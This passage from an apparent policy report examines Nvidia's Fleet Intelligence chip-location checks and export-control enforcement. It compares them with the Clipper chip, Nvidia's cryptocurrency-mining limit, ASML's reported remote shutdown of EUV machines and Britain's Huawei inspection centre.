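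The method also needs servers in the right places. If a data centre is 100 km from the Chinese border, the reply must reach even a server next door within a millisecond to rule out China, and signing it takes some of that time. The margin is much wider in Johor. Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's position further, because it must be within range of all of them. But a regulator who only wants to know that a chip is outside China does not need that precision, and a buyer has good reason to object to it.

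Timing measures the distance to whichever machine replied, so the check only works if the server can identify that machine. The chip must therefore sign the reply with a key that never leaves it. The random number must be new each time so that an old reply can't be reused.

Fleet Intelligence already checks a chip's identity through its signed attestation report, either daily or on request. Nvidia's description of this procedure does not mention timing the chip's reply, but a secure location check would need the signature to cover the timed reply itself.

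Nvidia offers the identity check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H20, H100 and H200, but without this check. Hopper chips have permanent identity keys, as Gu and colleagues found in the H100, so Nvidia may be able to add the check later. For now, the tool provides weaker evidence about the chips involved in many of the known smuggling cases.

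### The CSET study

In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. *Tracking AI Chips* compares ways to check where chips are, including timed checks, other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video or by mail. The researchers judged each method by whether its results could be verified, how accurate and secure it was, and how easily a regulator could repeat it.

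They found timed checks and physical inspections the most feasible, and recommended using them together. A central system would query the chips, and inspectors would visit when the replies looked suspicious. The inspections are useful because a slow reply is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that a chip has been moved.

CSET judged the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". It found timed checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to scale as companies deploy more chips. A server can query another thousand chips with little extra effort, while an inspector has to travel to see them.

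The researchers expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought the methods had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. Some supporters of the Chip Security Act have made bolder claims for the checks.

CSET advised regulators to let companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever method worked best or keep the flexible approach. CSET also wanted a single body to keep a record of where every chip was supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Without such a record, a server might confirm that a chip was in Jakarta, but no one would know whether it was allowed to be there.

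Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself, whereas CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict, because it could lose a large customer if the service exposed smuggling. An independent operator would address that conflict but would do little to reassure a buyer whose main worry is the US government, because BIS would decide who qualified. Some buyers might even prefer Nvidia, which has a commercial reason to keep them happy.

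### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The Megaspeed case shows what Nvidia's earlier checks could miss. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres and compared the equipment there with its shipping records. He said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to an unofficial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). But he also said Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

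Huang gave House members a less complete account two days earlier. According to the Republican summary quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped those sales. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat at the interview, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Huang did not concede that Megaspeed had diverted them.

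In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said Fleet Intelligence would help "detect and prevent chip smuggling" and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. The software is better suited to detection than prevention.

Signed reports from each chip would have given Nvidia's staff better evidence than the boxes they were allowed to see. Nvidia could have identified any chip it had shipped to Megaspeed that never reported. However, this works only if Nvidia knows which chips a company has, and Huang said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the media.

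Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other customers after Nvidia banned sales to it, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nvidia cannot notice a missing report from a chip it does not know Megaspeed owns, which is a good argument for CSET's central record. McGuire concludes more broadly that leaving the enforcement of export controls to private companies is risky.

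### Whether the software is still optional

In August 2025 Nvidia accepted optional software under the user's control but opposed controls built into the chip. Fleet Intelligence still has most of the features Nvidia approved of. Nvidia has disclosed it, the customer installs it, anyone can read the agent's code, and it cannot stop a chip, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

But a neocloud outside the United States that refuses Fleet Intelligence may not be able to buy more chips from Nvidia, so the software is no longer optional for it in the ordinary sense. The software remains optional for American neoclouds, which face no such requirement.

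Nvidia announced the requirement without giving a start date or explaining what would happen to a company that refused. In South-East Asia, a provider that refused reportedly could not become an official partner. Nvidia went further with Megaspeed and prohibited all sales and shipments, though for different reasons. In either case, chips the customer already owned would keep working.

The pressure on a customer therefore depends on how much it still needs to buy. A fast-growing neocloud whose clients expect the newest chips has almost no choice but to accept the requirement. A company that already has all the chips it wants, or that buys through intermediaries, can refuse with little consequence. The requirement may thus put the most pressure on honest companies that plan to expand.

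Fleet Intelligence is weaker than an enforceable limit built into the hardware, because the owner can switch it off and accept the consequences. For a buyer who depends on Nvidia, though, the practical difference may be small. Nvidia imposed the requirement without a new law or any change to the chip, and it could add further conditions in the same way. A buyer who finds nothing objectionable in the agent's code still has to consider what Nvidia might require before the next delivery.

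By December 2026 Nvidia was presenting location checks as a general principle. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026) summarises a company framework under which chipmakers must ensure that their customers comply with export controls, and each chip's identity and location must be verifiable. This framework does not contradict Nvidia's reasons for opposing a built-in kill switch in 2025, but the company can no longer describe location checks as simply a matter for the customer.

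### The November 2026 remote access rule

Two weeks before Nvidia's announcement, BIS restricted who could use advanced chips as well as where the chips could go. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). According to McGuire, the rule issued on 16 November prohibits them from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy.

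The rule also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Nvidia said it would apply the remote access rules worldwide, and it supported efforts in Congress to give them a firmer legal basis.

A location check does little to enforce the ban on renting. A chip in Johor that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is where it should be, even if a company in Beijing is using it over the internet. Fleet Intelligence can show that the chip is busy, but Nvidia does not say that it identifies who is renting the chip. The neocloud has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, which can be difficult when a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary outside China.

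The next day, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also called for talks. Xi Jinping was due to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen within days, and their countries' trade truce was due to expire in January.

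As Global Times reported it, the ministry objected to losing access to American chips and did not mention backdoors or tracking. In 2025 the CAC had demanded that Nvidia explain the security risks of a chip it could sell in China. Now the ministry was defending Chinese companies' freedom to rent Nvidia chips abroad, where Beijing had even less control over the hardware. The two positions are compatible if Beijing worries mainly about chips in China, and a trade ministry has different priorities from a security regulator. Still, officials convinced that Nvidia's chips were dangerous would have had less reason to protest.

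### Reactions in South-East Asia

Few South-East Asian cloud companies appear to have commented publicly on Fleet Intelligence. The most direct reaction comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported measures against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

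Those complaints were mainly about the new licensing rule. Rudometkin was much more relaxed about the software, and said his company would adopt it if promising to do so helped customers get approval for chips. In the remarks Martin reports, he did not mention the risk of surveillance or remote control, and seemed more concerned about the extra work and possible delays.

The sales executive's answer fits the argument that buyers outside China will tolerate location checks in exchange for easier access to chips. But he works for an American company, so his answer doesn't show what Malaysian neoclouds think, and a company that depends on Nvidia has reason to be polite about its tools. Customers who dislike the requirement may also be quietly looking for other suppliers. Nvidia can require its customers to install the software, but it can't offer them easier access to chips by itself, because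 BIS decides who gets a licence.

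## Three earlier products with outside control: the Clipper chip, mining limits and lithography machines

Official pressure makes Chinese companies' AI chip purchases hard to interpret, and few neoclouds elsewhere have said what they think of Nvidia's software. Three earlier products offer some evidence of how buyers behave when someone else keeps control of what they bought. Almost nobody outside the US government bought the Clipper chip, the 1990s encryption chip that Nvidia cited as a warning. In 2021, gamers and cryptocurrency miners eagerly bought Nvidia graphics cards with a built-in limit on mining. Chipmakers pay the Dutch company ASML more than €200 million for each of its most advanced machines, which ASML can reportedly shut down remotely.

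### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls but left the US government a way to listen. It began as a response to a device that the American telephone company AT&T announced in 1992. The device sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, writes that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, hurriedly planned an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. AT&T recalled the original model and announced a Clipper version in 1993.

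The alternative relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks encrypted messages. With Clipper, the third party was the government. Every chip had its own permanent secret key, called a unit key, and two federal agencies each held one share of it. The police could listen to a call as follows:

1. The two devices agree on a new session key, which encrypts only that call.
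2. The caller's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key. It adds its serial number and a short check value, encrypts the whole package with a key common to all such chips, and sends it with the call.
3. The other chip tests the package and will not decrypt the call if the test fails.
4. The police record the call and the package. They open the package with the common key and read the serial number.
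5. They give the serial number to the two agencies, which each return their share of the unit key. The combined shares unlock the session key, and the session key unlocks the call.

The split was meant to prevent misuse, since neither agency could unlock a call alone. Petrie's proposal to require several regulators' signatures on a chip licence uses the same idea.

The government announced all this openly, so its access was not a hidden backdoor. But the NSA kept the encryption algorithm secret until 1998, after the government had abandoned the project. Buyers knew that two agencies held the keys and had to trust the NSA's assurance that there was no other way in.

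Supporters of Clipper argued that it would still protect people better than what they had. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, pointed out that most Americans had minimal privacy on the telephone and that nobody had to use key escrow. An American company worried about foreign spies or competitors might have accepted the government's access in exchange for that protection.

Critics of the Clipper chip asked why criminals would choose a system the government had said it could decrypt. They also worried that thieves or foreign spies would target the database of keys. Similar objections apply to controls on AI chips today.

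### The flaw that Blaze found

In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, discovered that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while preventing the government from decrypting the messages. The receiving chip's test of the package was too weak, so a user could send a false package that passed the test but was useless for recovering the session key. The NSA had lent Blaze a card containing a closely related chip and given permission to publish the results.

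The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page. NIST replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was true for people who used the device as intended, but police have more reason to wiretap people who might not use it that way.

The flaw probably put off few ordinary customers, because it weakened the government's access rather than the customer's privacy. A buyer who disliked key escrow might have welcomed it. Blaze thinks the discovery may have hastened Clipper's end but that the scheme would have failed anyway.

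Blaze's discovery supports part of Nvidia's 2025 warning against built-in controls, since it shows that a leading intelligence agency can make a basic mistake in designing one. But the mistake let users escape the control and did not let a hacker take over other people's telephones, the danger Nvidia emphasised.

### Who bought Clipper

AT&T's device, which sold for over $1,000, was the only full product to use the Clipper chip. The government agreed to buy a large number to reward the company for cooperating. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note accompanying photographs of the device, that the government was its only major customer. Most of the units it bought stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years.

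Sales figures are scarce. *Clipper Chip*, an online history, puts production at a few thousand units, which went to government agencies. If that is right, total sales were only a few million dollars. The chip was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum.

Distrust of the government may not fully explain this failure, because the device had other problems. It worked only if the person at the other end had one too, so the first buyers had few people to call. It was also expensive, though the escrow chip was not the main reason. Crypto Museum gives the price of a programmed chip as $26, a small fraction of the cost of the finished device.

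Encryption software was a more serious competitor. By the 1990s ordinary computers could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware. Blaze argues that the market would never have accepted that requirement, even if the government had solved the problems of trust and security. Software also often let customers keep their messages private without giving anyone a copy of the key.

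Selling AT&T's original device alongside the Clipper version would have been the best way to separate these causes. The two devices came from the same company and did the same job, so a large difference in sales would have been good evidence that buyers objected to escrow. AT&T's recall of the original made that comparison impossible, so we don't know whether the original would have sold badly too.

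### The argument about foreign customers

The government offered Clipper as strong encryption that American companies could sell abroad. US law at the time treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could sell strong encryption freely at home but had little hope of getting the State Department licence they needed to export it. Supporters of the Chip Security Act make a similar offer when they argue that location checks would let Washington approve more sales.

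Foreign customers had reason to refuse Clipper products. A German bank with Clipper telephones would have had strong protection against everyone except the US government, which held the keys. German courts would have had no say in how the two American agencies used the keys. The bank could also buy from a non-American company, because the export controls restricted only American sellers. Walker (1994), in industry testimony about Clipper, said there was clear evidence that similar encryption products were available abroad and that foreign governments had not imposed similar controls.

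AT&T also made an exportable model of its device, but Schneier (2016), in *Own a Pair of Clipper Chips*, notes that this model used an insecure algorithm instead of the Clipper chip. A foreign customer had little reason to buy from AT&T, because one model gave the US government the keys and the other had encryption weak enough that skilled eavesdroppers might break it without them.

The fear of losing foreign sales was one of several pressures on the policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations researchers have given for its failure: wider public knowledge of cryptography, legal challenges to encryption rules, conflict with Congress, and industry's concern about global growth. It adds that earlier research did little to establish how much each mattered. There seem to be no figures for foreign orders that American companies lost because of Clipper. The industry's prediction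 of lost sales was reasonable, but companies dropped the product before many foreign customers had to decide whether to buy it.

By the end of the decade the government had abandoned key escrow and relaxed the export rules. The harm it had feared was slow to appear. Blaze reports that police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of them. Investigators had found other ways to get evidence, often through the computers at either end of the communication.

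### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that it would slow Ethereum mining on a new graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people for running an enormous number of repetitive calculations. Graphics cards do such calculations well, so miners were competing with gamers for scarce cards. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators received one in four of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, worth about $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021).

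According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by around 50%, while games ran normally. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of processors, CMPs, for professional miners.

In May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. All three models had first been sold without it, so Nvidia had its partners label the new cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the box and in online listings. (Hash rate is the speed at which a card mines.) Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed.

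Nvidia controlled how fast its customers' cards could mine, using the same kind of software it uses to manage its AI chips. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* explains that the new cards had firmware that required a recent driver. Owners therefore could not avoid the limit by installing a driver from before Nvidia introduced it.

### How gamers and miners reacted

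Gamers had little reason to object, since the limit did not affect games and might leave more cards for them. They did buy the cards. Retailers told TechSpot (2021) that RTX 3060 Ti cards with the limit sold as soon as they arrived if priced below $720. Some of those buyers may have been miners, and a shortage would have helped almost any card sell.

Miners kept buying too. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say* summarises PCMag interviews, including one with a miner called Teeter who owned about 95 graphics cards. Some were limited cards, which still made money. A limited card is worth buying to a miner if it earns more than it costs to buy and run.

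Second-hand prices give the clearest evidence of what the limit cost. A monthly survey in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) found that in November 2021, versions of the affected cards without the limit sold on eBay for about 10% to 20% more than versions with it. The RTX 3070 sold for $1,193 on average, so the difference was very roughly $120 to $240.

Limited cards sold for between 83% and 91% of the price of unlimited ones, although they mined half as fast. If mining had been their only use, they should have sold for about half as much. Demand from gamers probably explains much of why the price stayed above that level, because a limited card was worth as much to them as an unlimited one. Miners could also use limited cards for other cryptocurrencies.

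The 10% to 20% figure is approximate. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware had found it difficult to compare the two versions because many sellers did not say which one they were offering. That omission also makes Nvidia's labels less useful, because second-hand buyers, unlike shoppers who could read the box, might not learn about the limit until they tried to mine.

Sales of Nvidia's dedicated mining processors were disappointing by comparison. They brought in $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022, but only $24 million in its last quarter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Tom's Hardware thought miners did not want to pay the high prices. The processors also had no display outputs, so miners who quit could not resell them to gamers. Many miners evidently preferred a gaming card with a mining limit to a processor made only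 for mining.

Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 61% over the year to $12.5 billion, even though nearly all the current desktop gaming cards it shipped had the mining limit. The company said it had limited knowledge of how much miners contributed to demand. These figures rule out a large boycott, but they don't show that the limit increased sales, because cards were scarce and cryptocurrency prices had reached record highs.

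Gamers also probably gained little. In early December 2021, Tom's Hardware advised readers that the best way to get a graphics card at a reasonable price was to buy a complete computer, and that even then they could pay 25% to 50% over the card's list price.

### How the mining limit ended

In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that it had fully bypassed the limit on some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported. Card prices had been falling since at least the start of the year. In September Ethereum changed how it verified transactions and could no longer be mined with graphics cards, so the limit had almost no remaining purpose.

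Nvidia removed the limit in a driver released that October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). The company did not mention the change in the release notes. An owner noticed it when an RTX 3080 Ti mined twice as fast as before.

Nvidia had changed what customers' hardware could do in an ordinary update, without telling them. Customers were unlikely to complain because the update restored speed they had paid for, but Nvidia could technically have introduced a restriction in the same way. Its 2021 promise to leave existing cards alone was a commercial commitment, which customers believed because breaking it would have angered them.

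HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blames Crypto Crash For Sagging GPU Sales* reported that Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to October 2022 was $1.57 billion, 51% lower than a year earlier. Nvidia said the end of Ethereum mining might have increased second-hand sales and so reduced demand for new cards. This suggests that miners had bought many gaming cards despite the limit. The end of mining cannot explain the whole decline, because revenue had already fallen to $2.04 billion in the previous quarter, before Ethereum mining ended.

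### ASML's reported ability to disable its machines

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has bought more of these machines than anyone else.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that ASML could shut these machines down remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Its anonymous sources said American officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines in an invasion. They said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable them, and the Netherlands had run simulations to assess the risk.

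The machines need regular servicing and updates, and the sources said that ASML could force a shutdown as part of that process. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The public therefore knows of the function only through unnamed sources and has no technical description or demonstration of it.

TSMC probably knew more. Bloomberg's sources said ASML and TSMC both had ways to disable the machines. Eight months earlier TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had told CNN that nobody could control the company by force and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Liu did not mention a remote switch, and may have been thinking of the factory's need for foreign parts and engineers. Still, ASML is unlikely to have discussed the switch with governments and kept it from its largest EUV customer.

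### Why chipmakers buy the machines anyway

The simplest explanation is that chipmakers depend on the supplier. A chipmaker that objects to the switch cannot buy an EUV machine from anyone else, and without one it would struggle to compete in the most advanced chips. If TSMC refused the machines on principle, its competitors would still buy them.

The remote switch also adds less to ASML's power than it first appears to, because TSMC would depend on the company to keep its factories running even without it. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that the machines also need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan during an invasion.

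A remote shutdown would stop a lithography machine faster than a loss of service would. If an invading army captured a machine with enough spare parts for a few weeks of production, a shutdown would prevent that production. In a commercial dispute, a slow loss of service would at least give TSMC time to negotiate.

Some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts. These contracts give a company such as TSMC access to its own machines' systems, and ASML says it cannot see customers' confidential data. The contracts may make the relationship easier to accept, because the customer's engineers learn how the machines work and have less need to let outsiders in. But the customer still needs ASML's parts, and nothing in the report suggests that a joint contract lets the customer block a shutdown.

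TSMC and ASML also have similar interests if China invades Taiwan, the only situation for which anyone is known to have discussed using the switch. If China seized the factories, TSMC's management would lose the machines whether or not they still worked, so a shutdown would mainly hurt China. The prospect of a shutdown might also help deter an invasion by making the factories less valuable to capture, though a government prepared to go to war over Taiwan would have many other reasons for doing so. In the earlier model of a buyer's choice, TSMC therefore loses little from the switch, even if the chance of an invasion is not small.

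In peacetime, TSMC has some protection because ASML needs it too. If ASML disabled its biggest EUV customer's machines over a dispute, it would frighten its other customers, and only a handful of companies can use EUV. The United States and its allies also need TSMC's factories to keep working, since Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

Despite these shared interests, a hacker or a mistake could trigger a shutdown that neither company wanted, which would harm everyone who buys TSMC's chips. ASML also has to obey the Dutch government, which has restricted its exports at Washington's request. Even before a Dutch ban on exporting ASML's second most advanced machines took effect in 2024, American officials had asked the company to cancel some shipments to Chinese customers. TSMC therefore has to trust the Dutch and American governments as well as ASML, and its confidence depends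 on staying on good terms with both governments.

### What the cases can show about AI chips

The Clipper chip shows that disclosing a control is not enough to make it acceptable, and that the promise of easier exports may not persuade companies to adopt it. The case is a poor guide to how many customers would refuse an AI chip because of outside control. People who wanted encryption had cheap alternatives, while a Chinese company that gives up Nvidia's best chips has to train its models on slower ones. The main danger to Clipper customers was that the government could listen to their calls, but it could not switch off their telephones. The case is therefore more relevant to the data that Nvidia or BIS might collect than to a kill switch. It also doesn't show how buyers react when a rival government has the control, because the government that held Clipper's keys was also its main customer.

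Nvidia's mining limit is evidence that buyers will accept a disclosed restriction on something they don't need, and that even the buyers it targets may keep buying if the product is still worth the price. This helps explain why Chinese companies bought the H20 before the allegation, despite its reduced performance.

But the discount on limited cards cannot be used to estimate what a buyer would pay to avoid a kill switch. Miners knew exactly how much speed they would lose and when, while a data centre in Shanghai would have to guess whether a foreign government would one day disable its chips, and could lose them all at once. Nvidia also wanted miners to buy a different Nvidia product, whereas the US government might want a Chinese customer to have no advanced chips at all.

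Of the three products, ASML's EUV machines, which reportedly have a shutdown function, come closest to the control that China said it feared. TSMC's use of them shows that a sophisticated company can accept such control. However, TSMC would expect ASML to use the function against an invader, while a Chinese owner of AI chips would have to expect the US government to use one against the owner. No Chinese company has had to decide whether to buy an EUV machine, because the Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell them to China. Chinese factories have used older ASML equipment, including to make chips for a Huawei smartphone in 2023, but the reported shutdown function applies only to EUV machines.

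If the Dutch government lifted the ban, Chinese chipmakers would probably buy EUV machines even with a remote switch, because they have no comparable alternative. Beijing might allow the purchases for the same reason while funding a Chinese replacement. The purchases would be evidence of how badly China needed the machines, but weak evidence of whether it trusted ASML.

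## Inspection as a remedy: Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain spent ten years trying to settle doubts about the Chinese company Huawei similar to those China later raised about Nvidia. British telephone companies had bought large amounts of Huawei equipment, and the government worried about having it in critical networks. The government arranged for inspectors to read Huawei's source code and test its products instead of banning the equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

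### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget each year, so the inspectors worked for the company they were inspecting. The British government tried to offset this conflict of interest by controlling who worked there and what they examined. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products to inspect.

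In 2014 the government added an oversight board. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members were officials and people from the telecoms industry. According to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed. The board reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The government paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year.

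The auditors never found a serious breach. They did find that in 2020 Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, but the board thought this had done no harm. It was more concerned that an unspecified "contractual matter" had limited the NCSC's choice of products that year. So Huawei's ownership of the centre still mattered, even though British intelligence was in charge of the board.

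By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and a new building that British security officials and Huawei had approved for holding all of Huawei's source code. Inspectors could set up copies of the operators' networks there. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* records 39 product evaluations in 2018. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

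When inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details while the operators protected themselves, as happened in 2019.

### Matching the source code to the running software

Programmers write source code, and build tools turn it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. Reading the source code says little about a telephone network unless the same code produced the binary in use there. The centre's method of checking this, which it called binary equivalence, worked roughly as follows:

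1. Huawei gives the centre the complete source code for a product, along with the tools and settings it used to build it.
2. The centre builds its own binary from that code.
3. Inspectors compare the result with the official version that Huawei built in China. The two need not be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.
4. If the official version matches and an operator has installed that version, the inspectors have read the code that is running in the network.

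The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. Inspectors therefore seem to have worked from incomplete code for much of the centre's first six years. Yet towards the end of that period, the board's *2016 Annual Report* advised the government that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated".

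Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. Its build machines contained files left over from earlier work, and some of its tools could turn the same source code into different binaries. By 2018 the centre had matched only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could use the matched version.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds. Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain rather than by fixing its normal process, so the NCSC doubted the result would last. Britain's four mobile operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station, and inspectors had to examine the code of each one.

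### What the inspectors found

The inspectors found widespread bad engineering. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. With so many copies, engineers can easily fix a flaw in one and miss it in another. A later version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

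Inspectors also checked how the base station's software copied data in memory. A safe copying function takes the size of the destination and does not write past it, which prevents a common type of attack. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to copying functions were to unsafe ones. Some programmers had given the unsafe function a name that made it look safe. The oversight board suggested in its 2019 report that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice", apparently to get around Huawei's coding rules.

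Serious flaws can do as much damage as a backdoor. The board warned that an attacker who knew about them and could reach the equipment might read customers' traffic or stop part of a network from working. The NCSC knew of no case in Britain of anyone exploiting the flaws found in 2019.

In both 2019 and 2020 the board reported that the NCSC did not believe these defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The published explanation was a lack of basic engineering competence. That is plausible, since 70 copies of a library would be of little use to a spy agency. But the judgement covers only the defects the inspectors found. A programmer can disguise a deliberate weakness as a mistake, and a team of about 40 people could not rule out one well-hidden function in such a large body of code.

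The board began to offer only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment in 2018, and kept that rating in its next two reports. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. In 2020 it fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, according to the board's 2021 report, but the NCSC still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

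These defects did not lead Britain to exclude Huawei from 5G. In January 2020, after several years of critical reports, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, which connects phones and other devices through masts. It barred the company from the core, the more sensitive equipment that manages the network. The NCSC thought it could manage the remaining risk.

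In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei by requiring manufacturers anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using controlled American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Nearly all advanced chip production depended on such technology, so Huawei was likely to lose its supply of the processors in its network equipment.

The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or build a supply chain without American technology. It was not confident that Huawei could do the first safely, and thought the second would normally take decades. Either way, inspectors would have to assess unfamiliar equipment that Huawei had developed in a hurry, perhaps with untested tools. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in such products.

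The sanctions also obstructed the inspections. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list, so the new rule appeared to stop Huawei from sending the centre designs and binaries. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre to a separate company to get round this.

On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, attributed the decision to the American sanctions and did not mention a backdoor.

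The sanctions explain the ban on new equipment better than the order to remove what operators already had. The NCSC said in its analysis that inspections could continue to cover existing 5G equipment. It also warned that quickly removing Huawei from all British networks, fixed and mobile, would be riskier than leaving the equipment in place. Ministers chose a slower and narrower removal. They may have worried that future sanctions would prevent Huawei from maintaining its equipment, which the NCSC thought possible, or wanted to satisfy Washington and critics at home.

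### Progress on removal

In October 2022 the government made the 2027 deadline legally binding on 35 operators (the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022)). A witness had told the UK Parliament that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of the radio equipment in BT's 4G network, so the work was substantial. BT missed an earlier deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024).

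In March 2025 the minister responsible, Chris Bryant, told MPs that removal from 5G was on track but would not discuss individual companies (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025*, 2025). A year later BT's technology chief said the company had removed Huawei from all of its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network (The Mainstream, *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit*, 2026).

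The public cannot easily check whether the other operators are keeping up. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects progress figures for ministers. But when someone asked it for a list of breaches, it replied that it did not have one and that the responsible government department would have it (Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026)).

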